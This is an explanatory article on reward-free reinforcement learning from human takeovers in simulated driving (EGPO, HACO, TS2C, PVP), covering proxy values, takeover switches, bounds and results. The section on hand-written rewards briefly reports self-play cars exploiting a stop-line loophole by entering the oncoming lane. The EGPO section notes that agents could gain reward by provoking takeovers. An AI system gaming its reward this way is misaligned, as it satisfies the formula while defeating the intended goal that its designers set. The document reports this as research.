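# Learning from human takeovers without a reward: expert-guided policy optimization, human-AI copilot optimization and proxy value propagation

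## How can a driver's takeovers replace a reward?

Learning from takeovers is a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent improves by trial and error. In this branch, the agent practises under a supervisor who can take control at any moment. Most of the research uses simulated cars. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares the arrangement to a driving lesson, in which the learner steers and the instructor takes the wheel when a crash looks likely. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward, a number that a hand-written formula assigns to each step. Some takeover methods use no reward and train the agent only on when the supervisor stepped in and what the supervisor then did.

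Suppose a simulated car drifts towards a traffic cone. The person watching presses a paddle beside the steering wheel, steers around the cone and hands back control. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained agents with this equipment. If the takeover lasts two seconds and the simulator runs at ten steps a second, the software stores 20 steps. In the scheme of Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, each stored step holds four items:

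- the state s, meaning what the car's sensors measured;
- the overridden action a_n, which the agent proposed and the car never executed;
- the demonstrated action a_h, which the person executed in its place;
- the next state s′.

While the agent drives unaided, the software stores only the state, the agent's action and the next state. It doesn't store a reward then or during a takeover. In a takeover, the next state, s′, results from the person's steering, so the record doesn't show what the agent's proposed action, a_n, would have led to. The takeover itself is the only evidence that a_n was a mistake.

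### States, policies and values

In the *MetaDrive* simulator (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), a state is a list of numbers that includes the car's speed, heading and steering, its distance to the road edges, the position of the next checkpoints on the route, and 240 distance readings of up to 50 metres. An action sets the steering, acceleration and brake.

A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and in practice it is a neural network. A deterministic policy, written μ(s), always gives the same action for the same state. A stochastic policy, written π(a | s), gives a probability for each action, and the car executes an action drawn at random according to those probabilities. Random draws help an agent explore, but they also make the car jitter, which the person supervising it can see.

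Reinforcement learning judges an action by everything that follows from it, and counts later rewards for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A common choice in these experiments is 0.99 per step, so at ten steps a second a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The Q-value of an action is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

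Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Computing this sum directly would mean waiting for the end of every drive. The Bellman backup replaces the wait with an estimate from the very next step:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next action a′

Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains a network to make the two sides agree. Say the network gives a step a value of 9, the reward is 0.2, and the best action in the next state has a value of 10. The target is 0.2 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.1, so training pushes the 9 upwards. Over many updates, the effect of an event spreads back to earlier steps. The step just before a crash gets a low value first, then the step before that.

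If we delete r from the formula, the updates still run, but a network can satisfy the formula perfectly by outputting zero for every state and action. A reward-free method therefore needs another source of high and low values. A takeover provides one because it shows that, in state s, the person preferred their own action a_h to the agent's action a_n. The reward-free methods push Q(s, a_h) up and Q(s, a_n) down, then rely on TD learning to spread the difference to steps where nobody intervened. The resulting score is a proxy value, which represents human approval rather than predicted reward.

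These methods require off-policy learning, which means learning from steps that a different policy produced. The software keeps past steps in a buffer and draws random batches from it, so one takeover can contribute to many updates. An on-policy method, which learns only from the current policy's own actions, could not learn from the stretches when the person was driving.

### Who is driving during training

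The driver that produces the training data is a mixture of agent and supervisor, called the behaviour policy. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, give its simplest form. Let I(s) be 1 when the supervisor has control and 0 otherwise, and let π_n and π_h be the policies of agent and supervisor. Then the behaviour policy π_b is

π_b(a | s) = (1 − I(s)) π_n(a | s) + I(s) π_h(a | s)

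A supervisor usually reacts to what the agent is doing as well as to the road. Li, Peng and Zhou therefore let I depend on the agent's action too:

π_b(a | s) = (1 − I(s, a)) π_n(a | s) + G(s) π_h(a | s)

G(s) is the probability that the agent picks an action the person would reject. Suppose that near the cone the agent steers into it with probability 0.3, and the person rejects exactly those actions. Then G(s) = 0.3, so the agent's action goes through 70% of the time and the person's action replaces it the other 30%. If the agent's policy is deterministic, G(s) can only be 0 or 1.

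### The case against a hand-written reward

MetaDrive's built-in reward gives points for each metre of progress along the lane, adds a small bonus for speed, and ends with +10 for arriving or −5 for crashing or leaving the road. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced another widely used simulator, used a reward with five terms. It rewarded speed and progress, and penalised collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk and overlap with the opposite lane.

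Such formulas leave out most of what people mean by good driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) adds obedience to the law, fuel use, wear on the car, the passenger's experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Each needs a weight, and passengers, regulators and pedestrians would choose different weights. The paper also reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. In 13 of them, the reward depended partly on behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as on the outcomes themselves. This can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

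An agent can exploit the gap. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars with an eight-term reward on a map of Tartu, Estonia. One term penalised crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so some cars swung into the oncoming lane and passed the light without being penalised.

I would not read too much into this one example, though, and neither do the researchers who found it. Only about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected involved the loophole. The rest happened mostly because the training environment and the test simulator define running a light differently. Gigaflow, the earlier system they set out to reproduce, treated traffic lights in much the same way as far as they could tell, and it ran very few red ones. It scored 93 on a standard set of CARLA test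 routes, where their own cars scored about 30. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) also got good driving from a written reward, after finding that a simple reward kept working at larger training batches where a popular complex one failed.

A written reward can work, given enough simulated driving. Jaeger and colleagues used 300 million steps in CARLA, and Sisask and colleagues trained two models on 57 and 630 years of driving. No person could supervise that much, and the takeover methods that use a human supervisor are meant to need closer to an hour. Scale also leaves one problem unsolved. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that cars trained only among copies of themselves can settle on conventions that work well but are incompatible with human drivers. They address this by adding 30 minutes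 of human demonstrations.

The other motive is safety during training. Trial and error involves crashes, which are harmless in a simulator but unacceptable in a real car. A supervisor can prevent many of them by taking over.

### Why recorded driving is not enough

The obvious alternative to learning from a reward is to record a good driver and train a network to copy the driver's actions, which risks no crash during training. But when the network drives alone, a small steering error takes it slightly outside the situations in the recordings, where its next action is a little worse, and the errors build on one another. Researchers call this mismatch between the states in the data and the states the agent reaches distribution shift. Using a good driver makes the problem worse in a way, because good drivers rarely get close enough to a cone to show how to recover.

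Xue and colleagues put a bound on the mismatch. Let d_h and d_n describe how often the expert and the copy visit each state. Then

‖d_h − d_n‖₁ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × (average difference between their action probabilities)

With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99. When a supervisor intervenes during training, the corresponding bound compares the behaviour policy with the agent and gains an extra factor β, between 0 and 1, which is the share of the disagreement that falls in states where the supervisor has control. As takeovers become rarer, β falls and the training data look more like what the agent will meet on its own. But the bound is loose. The left side can never exceed 2, so the inequality for copying is informative only if the average difference on the right is below about 0.02. I take it as an argument about the direction of the effect more than its size.

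Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie later proved a stronger result about copying in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). The copy's error while driving can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even in systems where disturbances naturally die out, and for any algorithm that learns from expert recordings alone and returns a smooth, deterministic policy.

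The proof has exceptions. Copying can succeed if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. The lower bound also does not apply to some richer policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or generate actions with a diffusion model. The driving experiments of 2021 to 2023 compare takeover learning only with plain copying, so they do not show how it would compare with these newer imitation methods.

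### The methods used for comparison

Four of the usual competitors learn from an expert's actions and use no reward:

- Behaviour cloning (BC) is the plain copying just described.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) lets the agent drive in the simulator and trains it to produce trajectories that a second network cannot tell from the expert's. The agent can crash while it practises.
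- HG-DAgger (human-gated dataset aggregation) lets a person take over at will and clones the actions from those takeovers. It discards the agent's own driving.
- Intervention-weighted regression (IWR) also clones, and gives extra weight to the takeover steps. Like HG-DAgger, it does nothing to push the agent away from the overridden action.

The others learn from the simulator's reward, with no person present:

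- Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns Q-values off-policy and trains a stochastic policy, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied.
- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is also off-policy, and trains a deterministic policy.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy and limits how far each update can move the policy.
- Lagrangian safe-RL methods add a crash limit to SAC or PPO. They maximise R − λ(C − d), where R is the reward for a drive, C its crash cost and d the permitted cost. The weight λ rises while C exceeds d.

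### MetaDrive and CARLA

MetaDrive generates its maps procedurally. An algorithm picks a road block such as a curve, a roundabout or a junction, attaches it to the existing network, and discards it if the roads would overlap. The safety version scatters cones and broken-down vehicles on the roads. The simulator's basic graphics let it run at up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC.

Generated maps let researchers test an agent on roads it has never seen. For this reason, Peng, Li and colleagues preferred MetaDrive to CARLA, whose maps are fixed. They used 100 scenes for training and 50 others for testing, while the later human-supervised experiments used 50 for each. During testing, the agent drives without a supervisor. Its success rate is the share of episodes in which it reaches the destination. The simulator also counts crashes as safety violations, but the reward-free agents never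 receive this count.

Separating training maps from test maps matters because, as Li and colleagues found, agents trained on a single map did much worse on new maps than on the familiar one. The gap shrank as the number of training maps grew. But the test scenes come from the same generator as the training scenes. When they tried their agents on traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, training on more generated maps did not improve the agents' performance.

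CARLA offers more realistic images but fewer roads. It is open-source and runs on the Unreal game engine. It launched with two hand-built towns, Town 1 with 2.9 km of road for training and Town 2 with 1.4 km for testing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as a standard research platform. Li, Peng and Zhou kept this split, but Peng, Mo and colleagues trained and tested in Town 1, so their CARLA results don't measure driving on unfamiliar streets.

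### Four methods from one group

Expert-guided policy optimization (EGPO) appeared in 2021. Its supervisor was a guardian, a program that combines an expert policy with a rule for when to take over, and its agent still received a reward. In 2022, human-AI copilot optimization (HACO) replaced the guardian with a person and dropped the reward. In 2023, teacher-student shared control (TS2C) returned to a program and a reward, and addressed the case where the program drives poorly. Proxy value propagation (PVP) followed later that year, again with a person and no reward. Peng, Mo and colleagues designed it to fix problems they had seen in HACO, including jittery driving and the agent's tendency to forget what it had already been taught.

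Zhenghao Peng, Quanyi Li and Bolei Zhou co-wrote all four papers and the MetaDrive paper. One group therefore built both the methods and the main test environment, and ran many of the rival methods itself. This makes the papers easier to compare with one another, but a flaw in the shared setup could affect all of them.

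## What can an agent learn under a guardian program?

In EGPO, the first of the four methods, the instructor is a program. It doesn't get tired and applies the same rule at every step, so researchers can change one part of the setup, rerun hundreds of thousands of steps and compare the results. This makes EGPO useful for finding out which parts of learning from takeovers matter.

EGPO does use a reward throughout training, giving the agent points for progress towards the destination and +20 for arriving. The reward includes no penalty for crashes. MetaDrive counts crashes separately, and EGPO doesn't use that count, so the agent has to learn about danger mainly from the guardian.

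### The expert and the switch

Peng and colleagues built the guardian from an expert policy and a switch. They trained the expert beforehand with the Lagrangian version of PPO, using a long run and large batches of 160,000 steps. They also doubled the crash cost and added penalties for dangerous actions. The trained expert drove well but not perfectly, reaching its destination in 86% of test episodes.

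The switch checks how likely the expert would be to do what the agent proposes. Because the expert is a stochastic policy, it gives a probability for every action, including those it wouldn't normally choose. The rule has one threshold, η:

- If π_h(a | s) ≥ η, the car executes the agent's action a.
- If π_h(a | s) < η, the expert takes over, and the car executes an action drawn from π_h(· | s).

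Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so π_h(a | s) is a probability density rather than a probability. The amount of disagreement the switch allows therefore depends on how much the expert's own driving varies. Considering only steering, suppose the expert's actions near a cone follow a normal distribution centred on 0.3, where 1 means the wheel is turned fully left. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and η is 0.05, the switch accepts any steering within about 0.3 of the centre. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the margin shrinks to about 0.07. A very consistent expert therefore makes the guardian strict, even where many other actions would be just as safe.

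At η = 0 the guardian never takes over, and the method reduces to plain SAC. Peng and colleagues found that performance fell as η rose above 0.05, and they attributed this to the agent having less freedom to explore.

### Learning from both drivers

The software stores the executed action, the reward and the next state, whether the agent or the guardian is driving. TD learning uses these steps to train the value network on the outcomes of executed actions. The car never executes the overridden actions, so the data contains no outcomes for them. The network may keep assigning such an action a mistakenly high value, and the agent may keep proposing it.

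To fill the gap, Peng and colleagues borrowed from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a technique for training on fixed recordings, where the same problem arises. CQL lowers the values of actions the agent would choose and raises the values of actions in the data. EGPO applies it only to the takeover steps. The full value loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = w × ( E[Q(s, a) for a from π_n] − E[Q(s, a) for a from π_h] ) + ½ E[(y − Q(s, a))²]

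The first two averages run over takeover states, and the last runs over all stored steps. The weight w was 3 in the experiments. The target y is the usual TD target with SAC's bonus for varied actions:

y = r + γ E[Q(s′, a′) − α log π_n(a′ | s′)]

If the network values the agent's likely action near the cone at 12 and the expert's action at 10, the CQL part adds 3 × (12 − 10) = 6 to the loss. Training can reduce this by lowering the 12, raising the 10 or both. If the agent chooses actions exactly as the expert does, the two averages cancel, which leaves only TD learning from the reward.

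The policy network then learns to prefer actions with high values, as in SAC. EGPO also penalizes the agent for causing takeovers, because the agent could otherwise collect reward by letting the expert drive.

### How well the agent drove alone

Peng and colleagues trained the agent for about 200,000 steps and repeated the run with five random seeds. On the unfamiliar test scenes, with no guardian, it reached its destination in 85% of episodes, compared with 86% for the expert. It averaged 0.56 crashes per episode, compared with the expert's 1.26.

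No other method came close to EGPO. SAC and PPO, with crash penalties added to the reward, reached 0.68 and 0.41, and their Lagrangian versions reached 0.65 and 0.43. Four other methods learned from 250,000 steps of the expert's driving. Behaviour cloning reached 0.57 and GAIL 0.60. DAgger, in which the expert repeatedly corrects newly collected data, reached 0.66. CQL on its own, which also uses the recorded rewards, reached 0.72. Behaviour cloning had the fewest crashes, 0.13 per episode, but its cars averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO's.

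These comparisons favour EGPO because the 200,000 steps don't include the expert's training, and plain SAC and PPO had no expert to help them. Anyone who already has a policy that succeeds 86% of the time also has little use for a second one that succeeds 85% of the time. The result is more interesting as evidence that the agent learned nearly all of its expert's skill from takeovers.

### Which parts of EGPO matter

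Peng and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method, one at a time:

| Version of EGPO | Test success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.85 ± 0.05 |
| Rule-based switch | 0.57 ± 0.09 |
| No PID controller | 0.67 ± 0.10 |
| No CQL term | 0.80 ± 0.08 |
| Reward always zero | 0.79 ± 0.06 |

The rule-based switch hurt performance the most of these. It handed control to the expert whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or to the edge of the road. The expert drove as well as before, and only the timing of the takeovers changed. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of writing rules for every dangerous situation. A car can be heading into danger while it is still far from everything, and driving close to another vehicle can be normal in traffic.

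A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller adjusts the penalty for takeovers. The plain Lagrangian update tends to overshoot, which makes the penalty swing and training unstable. The PID controller also responds to how far takeovers currently exceed the limit and how fast that excess is changing, which damps the swings.

The drops of 0.05 and 0.06 in the last two rows could be partly chance, since each version was run with five seeds and had a spread of 0.05 to 0.08. The agent reached 0.80 without the CQL term, when it learned from the reward and the penalty for takeovers, and 0.79 without the reward, when it learned from the expert's actions and the penalty. For this task, the reward and the demonstrations seem to have carried much the same information, so either could replace the other.

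### The run with no reward

The run with the reward r set to zero mattered most for later work. The CQL term still separated good actions from bad ones in takeover states, and TD learning could spread the difference to other states. The agent beat every imitation method in the comparison, and even CQL trained with rewards. Peng and colleagues concluded that EGPO could be a practical way to imitate an expert online. They also tried a person as the guardian on a single map, with good results. HACO later combined the zero reward with a human guardian.

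The run doesn't show that a reward is unnecessary in general. Peng and colleagues had trained the expert on a carefully adjusted reward formula, so the agent still learned from that reward indirectly. The guardian was also far more thorough than a person could be. It checked every step against an exact probability, whereas a person notices some mistakes late and misses others. In 2021, it was still an open question whether human takeovers could replace the guardian's.

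### Weaker experts

EGPO assumes an expert that drives well. To test weaker guardians, Peng and colleagues saved two versions of the expert partway through its training, with success rates of 60% and 30%, and used each as the guardian. Better experts led to fewer crashes during training and to agents that collected more reward. This fits their theoretical bound on training risk, which grows with the expert's error rate.

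They suggest that a half-trained expert makes the switch erratic. The expert's probabilities are a poor guide to what is safe, so the switch interrupts good actions, lets bad ones through and disrupts the agent's exploration. The value loss adds a second problem, because its CQL term raises the value of whatever the expert did during a takeover, including mistakes. The reward can eventually correct this, but only if the agent gets to try the better action, and the switch blocks actions the expert considers unlikely.

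### Comparing returns instead of actions

TS2C keeps the program and the reward but changes the test for a takeover. Xue and colleagues explain the change with an example in which the agent's car is behind a slow vehicle. The agent proposes to steer left and overtake, but the expert is cautious and would stay behind. A switch that compares their actions detects the disagreement at each step and gives the expert control. The car never overtakes, so the buffer never contains an example that would let the agent learn that overtaking brings more reward.

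For their analysis, Xue and colleagues use a close relative of EGPO's rule. The expert takes over when the agent is unlikely to choose the expert's actions:

E[log π_n(a | s) for a from π_h] < ε

TS2C replaces this with a comparison of expected returns, meaning the discounted rewards that follow. The expert takes over only if

V_h(s) − E[Q_h(s, a) for a from π_n] > ε

V_h(s) is the expected return if the expert drives from state s onwards. Q_h(s, a) is the expected return if the car executes action a once and the expert drives from then on. The difference, V_h(s) − Q_h(s, a), is the expected return lost by letting the agent take action a for one step.

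Suppose staying behind the slow vehicle has an expected return of 40. If the agent steers left for one step and the expert then drives, the expected return is 39.5. This loss of 0.5 is below the threshold of 1.2 that Xue and colleagues used, so the agent keeps control. If another car were coming up fast in the left lane, the same movement might lower the expected return by 15, and the expert would take over.

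At each step, the value-based switch checks only that the agent's action would lose little reward if the cautious expert finished the drive, without estimating the value of the whole overtaking manoeuvre. This check is enough to let the agent overtake, and the agent's own value network can then learn from the reward that overtaking was worthwhile. Xue and colleagues show this in MetaDrive, where a car under the action-based switch kept following the vehicle in front, while a car under the value-based switch pulled out and passed.

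### What the theorems guarantee

Xue and colleagues support the new switch with three theorems. The first, Theorem 3.2, holds for any switch. It is the bound on distribution shift from the discussion of recorded driving, applied to takeovers:

‖d_b − d_n‖₁ ≤ βγ/(1 − γ) × E‖π_h(· | s) − π_n(· | s)‖₁

Here d_b describes how often the behaviour policy visits each state, and β is again the share of the disagreement between expert and agent that occurs in states where the expert has control.

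Theorem 3.3 concerns the action-based switch. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy, R_max the largest reward for one step, and H the average entropy of the expert's choices, which measures how random they are. Then

|J(π_b) − J(π_h)| ≤ √2 (1 − β) R_max √(H − ε) / (1 − γ)²

While the action-based switch is in use, the agent and expert together can't do much worse or much better than the expert alone. According to Xue and colleagues, the upper limit is why a mediocre expert holds the agent back.

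Theorem 3.4 gives the value-based switch a floor and no ceiling:

J(π_b) ≥ J(π_h) − (1 − β)ε / (1 − γ)

The difference between the two returns equals the discounted sum of what each executed action gains or loses compared with the expert's driving. The average loss is zero when the expert has control, and the switch limits the loss to ε per step when the agent does. Even if the agent drives all the time, the total loss is therefore at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). The appendix states the theorem in this slightly weaker form, without the factor (1 − β).

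The order of the possible loss falls from 1/(1 − γ)² to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, it falls from 10,000 to 100. Xue and colleagues conclude that the value-based switch has the better guarantee, and they make the same argument for crashes during training.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the numbers are weaker than they look:

- No policy can have a return above R_max/(1 − γ), which is 100 R_max here. The bound in Theorem 3.3 drops below that only if (1 − β)√(H − ε) is under about 0.007. In most cases it neither protects the agent nor holds it back. By the usual definition of entropy, the derivation should also give −H − ε under the root, so the exact expression is unreliable.
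- The two thresholds measure different things. In Theorem 3.3, ε is a log-probability. In Theorem 3.4 it is an amount of reward, and anyone who set it in proportion to the highest possible return would get 1/(1 − γ)² back.
- With ε = 1.2 and rare takeovers, Theorem 3.4 allows a loss of about 120. The strong expert in the EGPO experiments collected about 392 per drive before discounting, so the guarantee permits the loss of a large part of the return.
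- Theorems 3.3 and 3.4 describe the agent and expert driving together. To get from there to the agent driving alone, the appendix adds a term of order β/(1 − γ)², whichever switch is in use.

The theorems are most useful for showing that staying close to the expert's actions limits how far the pair can improve on the expert, while staying close to the expert's returns does not. How much this difference matters in practice has to be judged from the experiments.

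### Ten estimates of the expert's returns

The theorems assume that the switch knows V_h and Q_h exactly, but in practice Xue and colleagues had to estimate them. They let the expert drive alone for 50,000 steps, with random noise added to its actions so that the car would also visit states the expert normally avoids. They then trained an ensemble, or group, of value networks on these steps and their rewards.

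The ensemble has ten networks with the same design and the same data but different random starting weights. In familiar situations they tend to agree. In situations unlike anything in the data, each extrapolates in its own way, and their estimates spread out. TS2C uses both facts. The expert takes over if either condition holds:

- The average estimate for the expert's action exceeds the average estimate for the agent's action by more than 1.2.
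- The variance of the ten estimates for the agent's action exceeds 2.5.

The second condition covers cases where the ensemble has no sound basis for a comparison. Xue and colleagues chose the two thresholds to keep the average takeover rate below 5%. Performance fell when they removed the ensemble, but changed little when they adjusted the variance threshold. As in EGPO, the agent is penalized for causing takeovers.

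### Results with strong, middling and weak experts

Xue and colleagues used PPO policies saved at three stages of training as experts with high, medium and low performance. They kept EGPO's split between training and test scenes and used four random seeds. The comparison included EGPO and Importance Advising, a 2013 method in which the expert takes over in states where its possible actions differ widely in value.

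TS2C agents learned to drive well within 200,000 steps whichever expert supervised them, and they outperformed the medium and low experts. EGPO and Importance Advising did much worse with those two experts. The takeover rate fell quickly under TS2C but stayed high under EGPO, where the expert stepped in whenever the agent drove differently from the expert.

TS2C differs from EGPO in several ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the switch caused the difference in results. Xue and colleagues came closer to isolating the switch's effect by putting an action-based switch into TS2C and changing nothing else, and the agent performed poorly.

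They also tried experts trained by different methods. EGPO failed badly with an expert trained by SAC. The SAC expert's actions were less random than the PPO expert's, so the agent's proposals more often fell outside what the expert considered likely, as in the example of the narrow bell curve. TS2C doesn't use the expert's probabilities, and it worked with experts from PPO, SAC and behaviour cloning.

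Outside driving, TS2C still did well, but EGPO's results were more mixed. TS2C beat plain SAC on all three of the study's tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers use for simple robots. EGPO did best of all on Pendulum but did poorly on Hopper and Walker, where the agent controls a one-legged and a two-legged robot. Xue and colleagues point out that an action in Pendulum is a single number, so a mediocre expert's action is never far from the best one and a small correction is enough. With several joints to control, the best action can be far from the expert's, and EGPO's switch blocks it.

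### A test by another group

Outside work reports somewhat better results for EGPO. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained agents to change lanes on a simulated highway. Their expert had trained on an easier task that rewarded only distance travelled, so it had never learned to head for a particular lane. In medium traffic, it drove safely but earned an average reward of only 30.4 on the new task.

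An EGPO agent earned 44.6. If the same expert supervised it, as the study's design suggests, the agent scored almost 50% higher than its supervisor. The reward probably explains this, because it carried information about the target lane that the expert couldn't provide. The task also had only five actions, such as accelerating or moving left, which may have made it easier for the agent's choices to pass the switch. A mediocre expert can slow an EGPO agent's learning, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on the agent's performance.

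Huang and colleagues' own method did better still, with a reward of 47.3, crashes in 1% of episodes against EGPO's 3%, and fewer takeovers. Takeovers depend on a safety cost, based on the time gap to nearby vehicles, rather than on actions or returns. The agent drives until this cost passes a threshold, which rises as the agent improves, and the expert then drives for the rest of the episode. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes an earlier version in which any nonzero safety cost triggers the takeover. In both, the expert only has to know how to avoid danger, which is a lower standard than driving well.

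### Why reward-free training can't simply borrow the remedy

TS2C needs a reward because it estimates V_h and Q_h from rewards and its switch compares returns. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that methods that generate their own training signals might make up for a missing reward.

The proxy values of the reward-free methods aren't suitable for this as they stand, because training sets them to favor the supervisor. A switch that compared them would tend to choose the supervisor's action whether the supervisor was good or bad. The remedy for weak supervisors therefore doesn't work in reward-free training without other information about which action was better.

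*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tries to supply one. When a person takes over, an ensemble like TS2C's compares the person's action with that of a simple rule-based driver, and the car executes whichever has the higher estimated return. The agent learns without a reward, but the ensemble, which decides whom the agent should learn from, trains on rewards recorded while a person drives during a warm-up period.

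This helped when supervisors were inexperienced. When they had less than an hour of practice in MetaDrive, agents reached a success rate of 0.83, against 0.75 for HACO. When supervisors had at least 20 hours, the rates were 0.85 and 0.82, a difference well within the variation between runs. The ensemble selected the practised drivers' actions in about 60% to 70% of takeover steps. It selected the inexperienced drivers' actions almost never towards the end of training, so by then the agents they supervised were learning mostly from the rule-based driver. On its own, that driver reached only 31% of its destinations, often because it got stuck behind obstacles.

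Copying a supervisor's mistakes can hurt a robot's performance. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), people corrected real robots, sometimes badly. HG-DAgger, which clones the corrections, learned quickly at first, but on one task its success rate dropped to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. A method that balanced copying against reinforcement learning reached a steady 100% after an hour.

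An agent may also be able to learn from the timing of the takeovers. *RLIF* (2023) trains an agent on the supervisor's decision to step in, so the actions that follow don't have to be good. With an expert rated at only 15% on a simulated walking task, the agent reached a score above 100. The simulated supervisor walked poorly but judged well when to step in, because it timed its takeovers by comparing values. Agents did worse when takeovers came at random moments, and the gap was largest with the weakest experts.

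## How does human-AI copilot optimization turn takeovers into values?

HACO puts a person in the place of EGPO's guardian, so nobody has to train an expert beforehand or choose a threshold for takeovers.

HACO also trains its agent without a reward. MetaDrive still calculates one, which Li and colleagues used to train competing methods and to score finished agents, but their released code hides it from the HACO agent. EGPO had already worked with its reward set to zero, but its guardian checked every step. A HACO supervisor watches the car on a screen and sees an action only through its effect, usually a moment after the agent takes it, so HACO has to build its values from a rougher signal.

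### What the agent tries to maximise

Training adjusts the agent's policy π_n to make this average as large as possible, for actions a drawn from the policy:

E[Q(s, a) − α log π_n(a | s) − Q_int(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the proxy value. The middle term is the entropy bonus, which favours varied actions, and α sets its weight. Q_int predicts the intervention cost, HACO's version of EGPO's penalty for causing takeovers.

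One network learns Q and another learns Q_int. Later work kept much of this design. *Sky-Drive* (2025) describes a simulation platform for studying people and AI drivers together. It tested HAIM-DRL, a reward-free method that also compares the values of the agent's and the person's actions and penalizes takeovers.

### One step of training

HACO's training algorithm repeats this sequence:

1. The agent reads the state s and draws an action a_n from its policy.
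2. The person decides whether to take over. In a takeover the car executes the person's action a_h, and otherwise it executes a_n.
3. If a takeover has just begun, the software calculates an intervention cost from the difference between a_n and a_h. At every other step the cost is zero.
4. The software stores the state, a_n, a marker for whether the person had control, a_h if there was one, and the next state.
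5. The software draws a random batch of stored steps and updates the proxy values, the predicted intervention cost and the policy.

Suppose the agent drives straight at a cone, with a steering value of 0, and the person takes over and steers left at 0.3. The software stores 0 as the overridden action and 0.3 as the demonstrated one. The agent keeps proposing actions during the rest of the takeover, and the software records all of them as overridden, although the person can't see them. A second later the agent might propose 0.28 while the person steers at 0.3, and the software would record 0.28 as rejected even though the person would probably have accepted it.

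Li and colleagues limit the intervention cost to the first step of a takeover because the agent's action at that step triggered it, but they don't limit the proxy value loss to that step. This may do little damage when the human's and agent's actions are nearly equal, since the network will give them similar values and the upward and downward pushes mostly cancel. It could do more when the agent proposes a different manoeuvre that would also have been safe.

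### The proxy value loss

At takeover steps, HACO trains the network to rank the person's action above the agent's. The preference term is

E[I(s, a_n) × (Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h))]

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Training lowers the first value and raises the second. Once the order is right the term is negative, but it can always become more negative, so training keeps widening the gap.

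Like EGPO's extra term, this comes from conservative Q-learning, but HACO applies it to different actions. In EGPO, Peng and colleagues lowered the values of new actions drawn from the current policy, so the effect faded as the agent came to drive like its expert. HACO lowers the value of the agent's proposed action stored at the time of the takeover, so training can keep lowering that value long after the agent has stopped proposing the action.

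The preference term gives no information about steps at which nobody intervened. TD learning covers these, through the term

E[(y − Q(s, â))²], with y = γ E[Q(s′, a′) − α log π_n(a′ | s′)]

Here â is the action the car executed, whether the human or the agent chose it, and a′ is an action drawn from the agent's current policy in the next state. This is SAC's usual target without the reward term.

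Suppose the car drives for one step without help and reaches the state in which the person once started to steer around the cone. If the agent has since learned to steer the same way, and that action has a value of 25, the previous step gets a target of 0.99 × 25 = 24.75, ignoring the entropy bonus. The step before that gets about 24.5. In this way, the value learned from the takeover spreads to earlier steps where the person did not intervene.

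With a weight β on the preference term, the whole loss is

L = E[(y − Q(s, â))² + β I(s, a_n) (Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h))]

The published equation shows no weight, but the paper's list of settings gives the CQL term a weight of 10.

### Why the actions need to vary

TD learning carries values back only along steps that the car has driven. Suppose the person has shown how to pass the cone by changing lanes early, which gives high values to states in the next lane. If the agent always approaches along the same line, it seldom enters that lane by itself. The buffer then holds few steps that lead from the approach into the high-value states, so TD learning can seldom carry their values back. Li and colleagues added the entropy bonus for this reason. It makes the steering more varied, so some approaches will reach the next lane, and the person can stop the dangerous ones.

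The bonus for an action is −α log π_n(a | s), which is larger for less likely actions. If steering follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, −log π_n averages about 0.73. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it averages about −0.88, so the bonus becomes a penalty on average for a very consistent policy.

Because there is no reward, this is the only part of the target y that doesn't come from another Q-value. It can raise values even if nobody intervenes. At α = 0.1, an average of 0.73 at every step would eventually add about 7 to every value. An equal increase everywhere doesn't make one route better than another, so the agent still needs takeovers to learn where to go.

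Li and colleagues didn't test HACO without the entropy bonus, so it is hard to tell how much the bonus contributes. In the PVP paper, Peng and colleagues ran a similar test in CARLA by giving HACO a deterministic policy, which has no randomness in its actions for the bonus to reward. This version had a success rate of 0.20, compared with 0.40 for the usual version, but its agents completed almost the same share of their routes (0.49 compared with 0.52). The paper doesn't report how much these figures varied between runs, so the difference in success rate could be due to chance.

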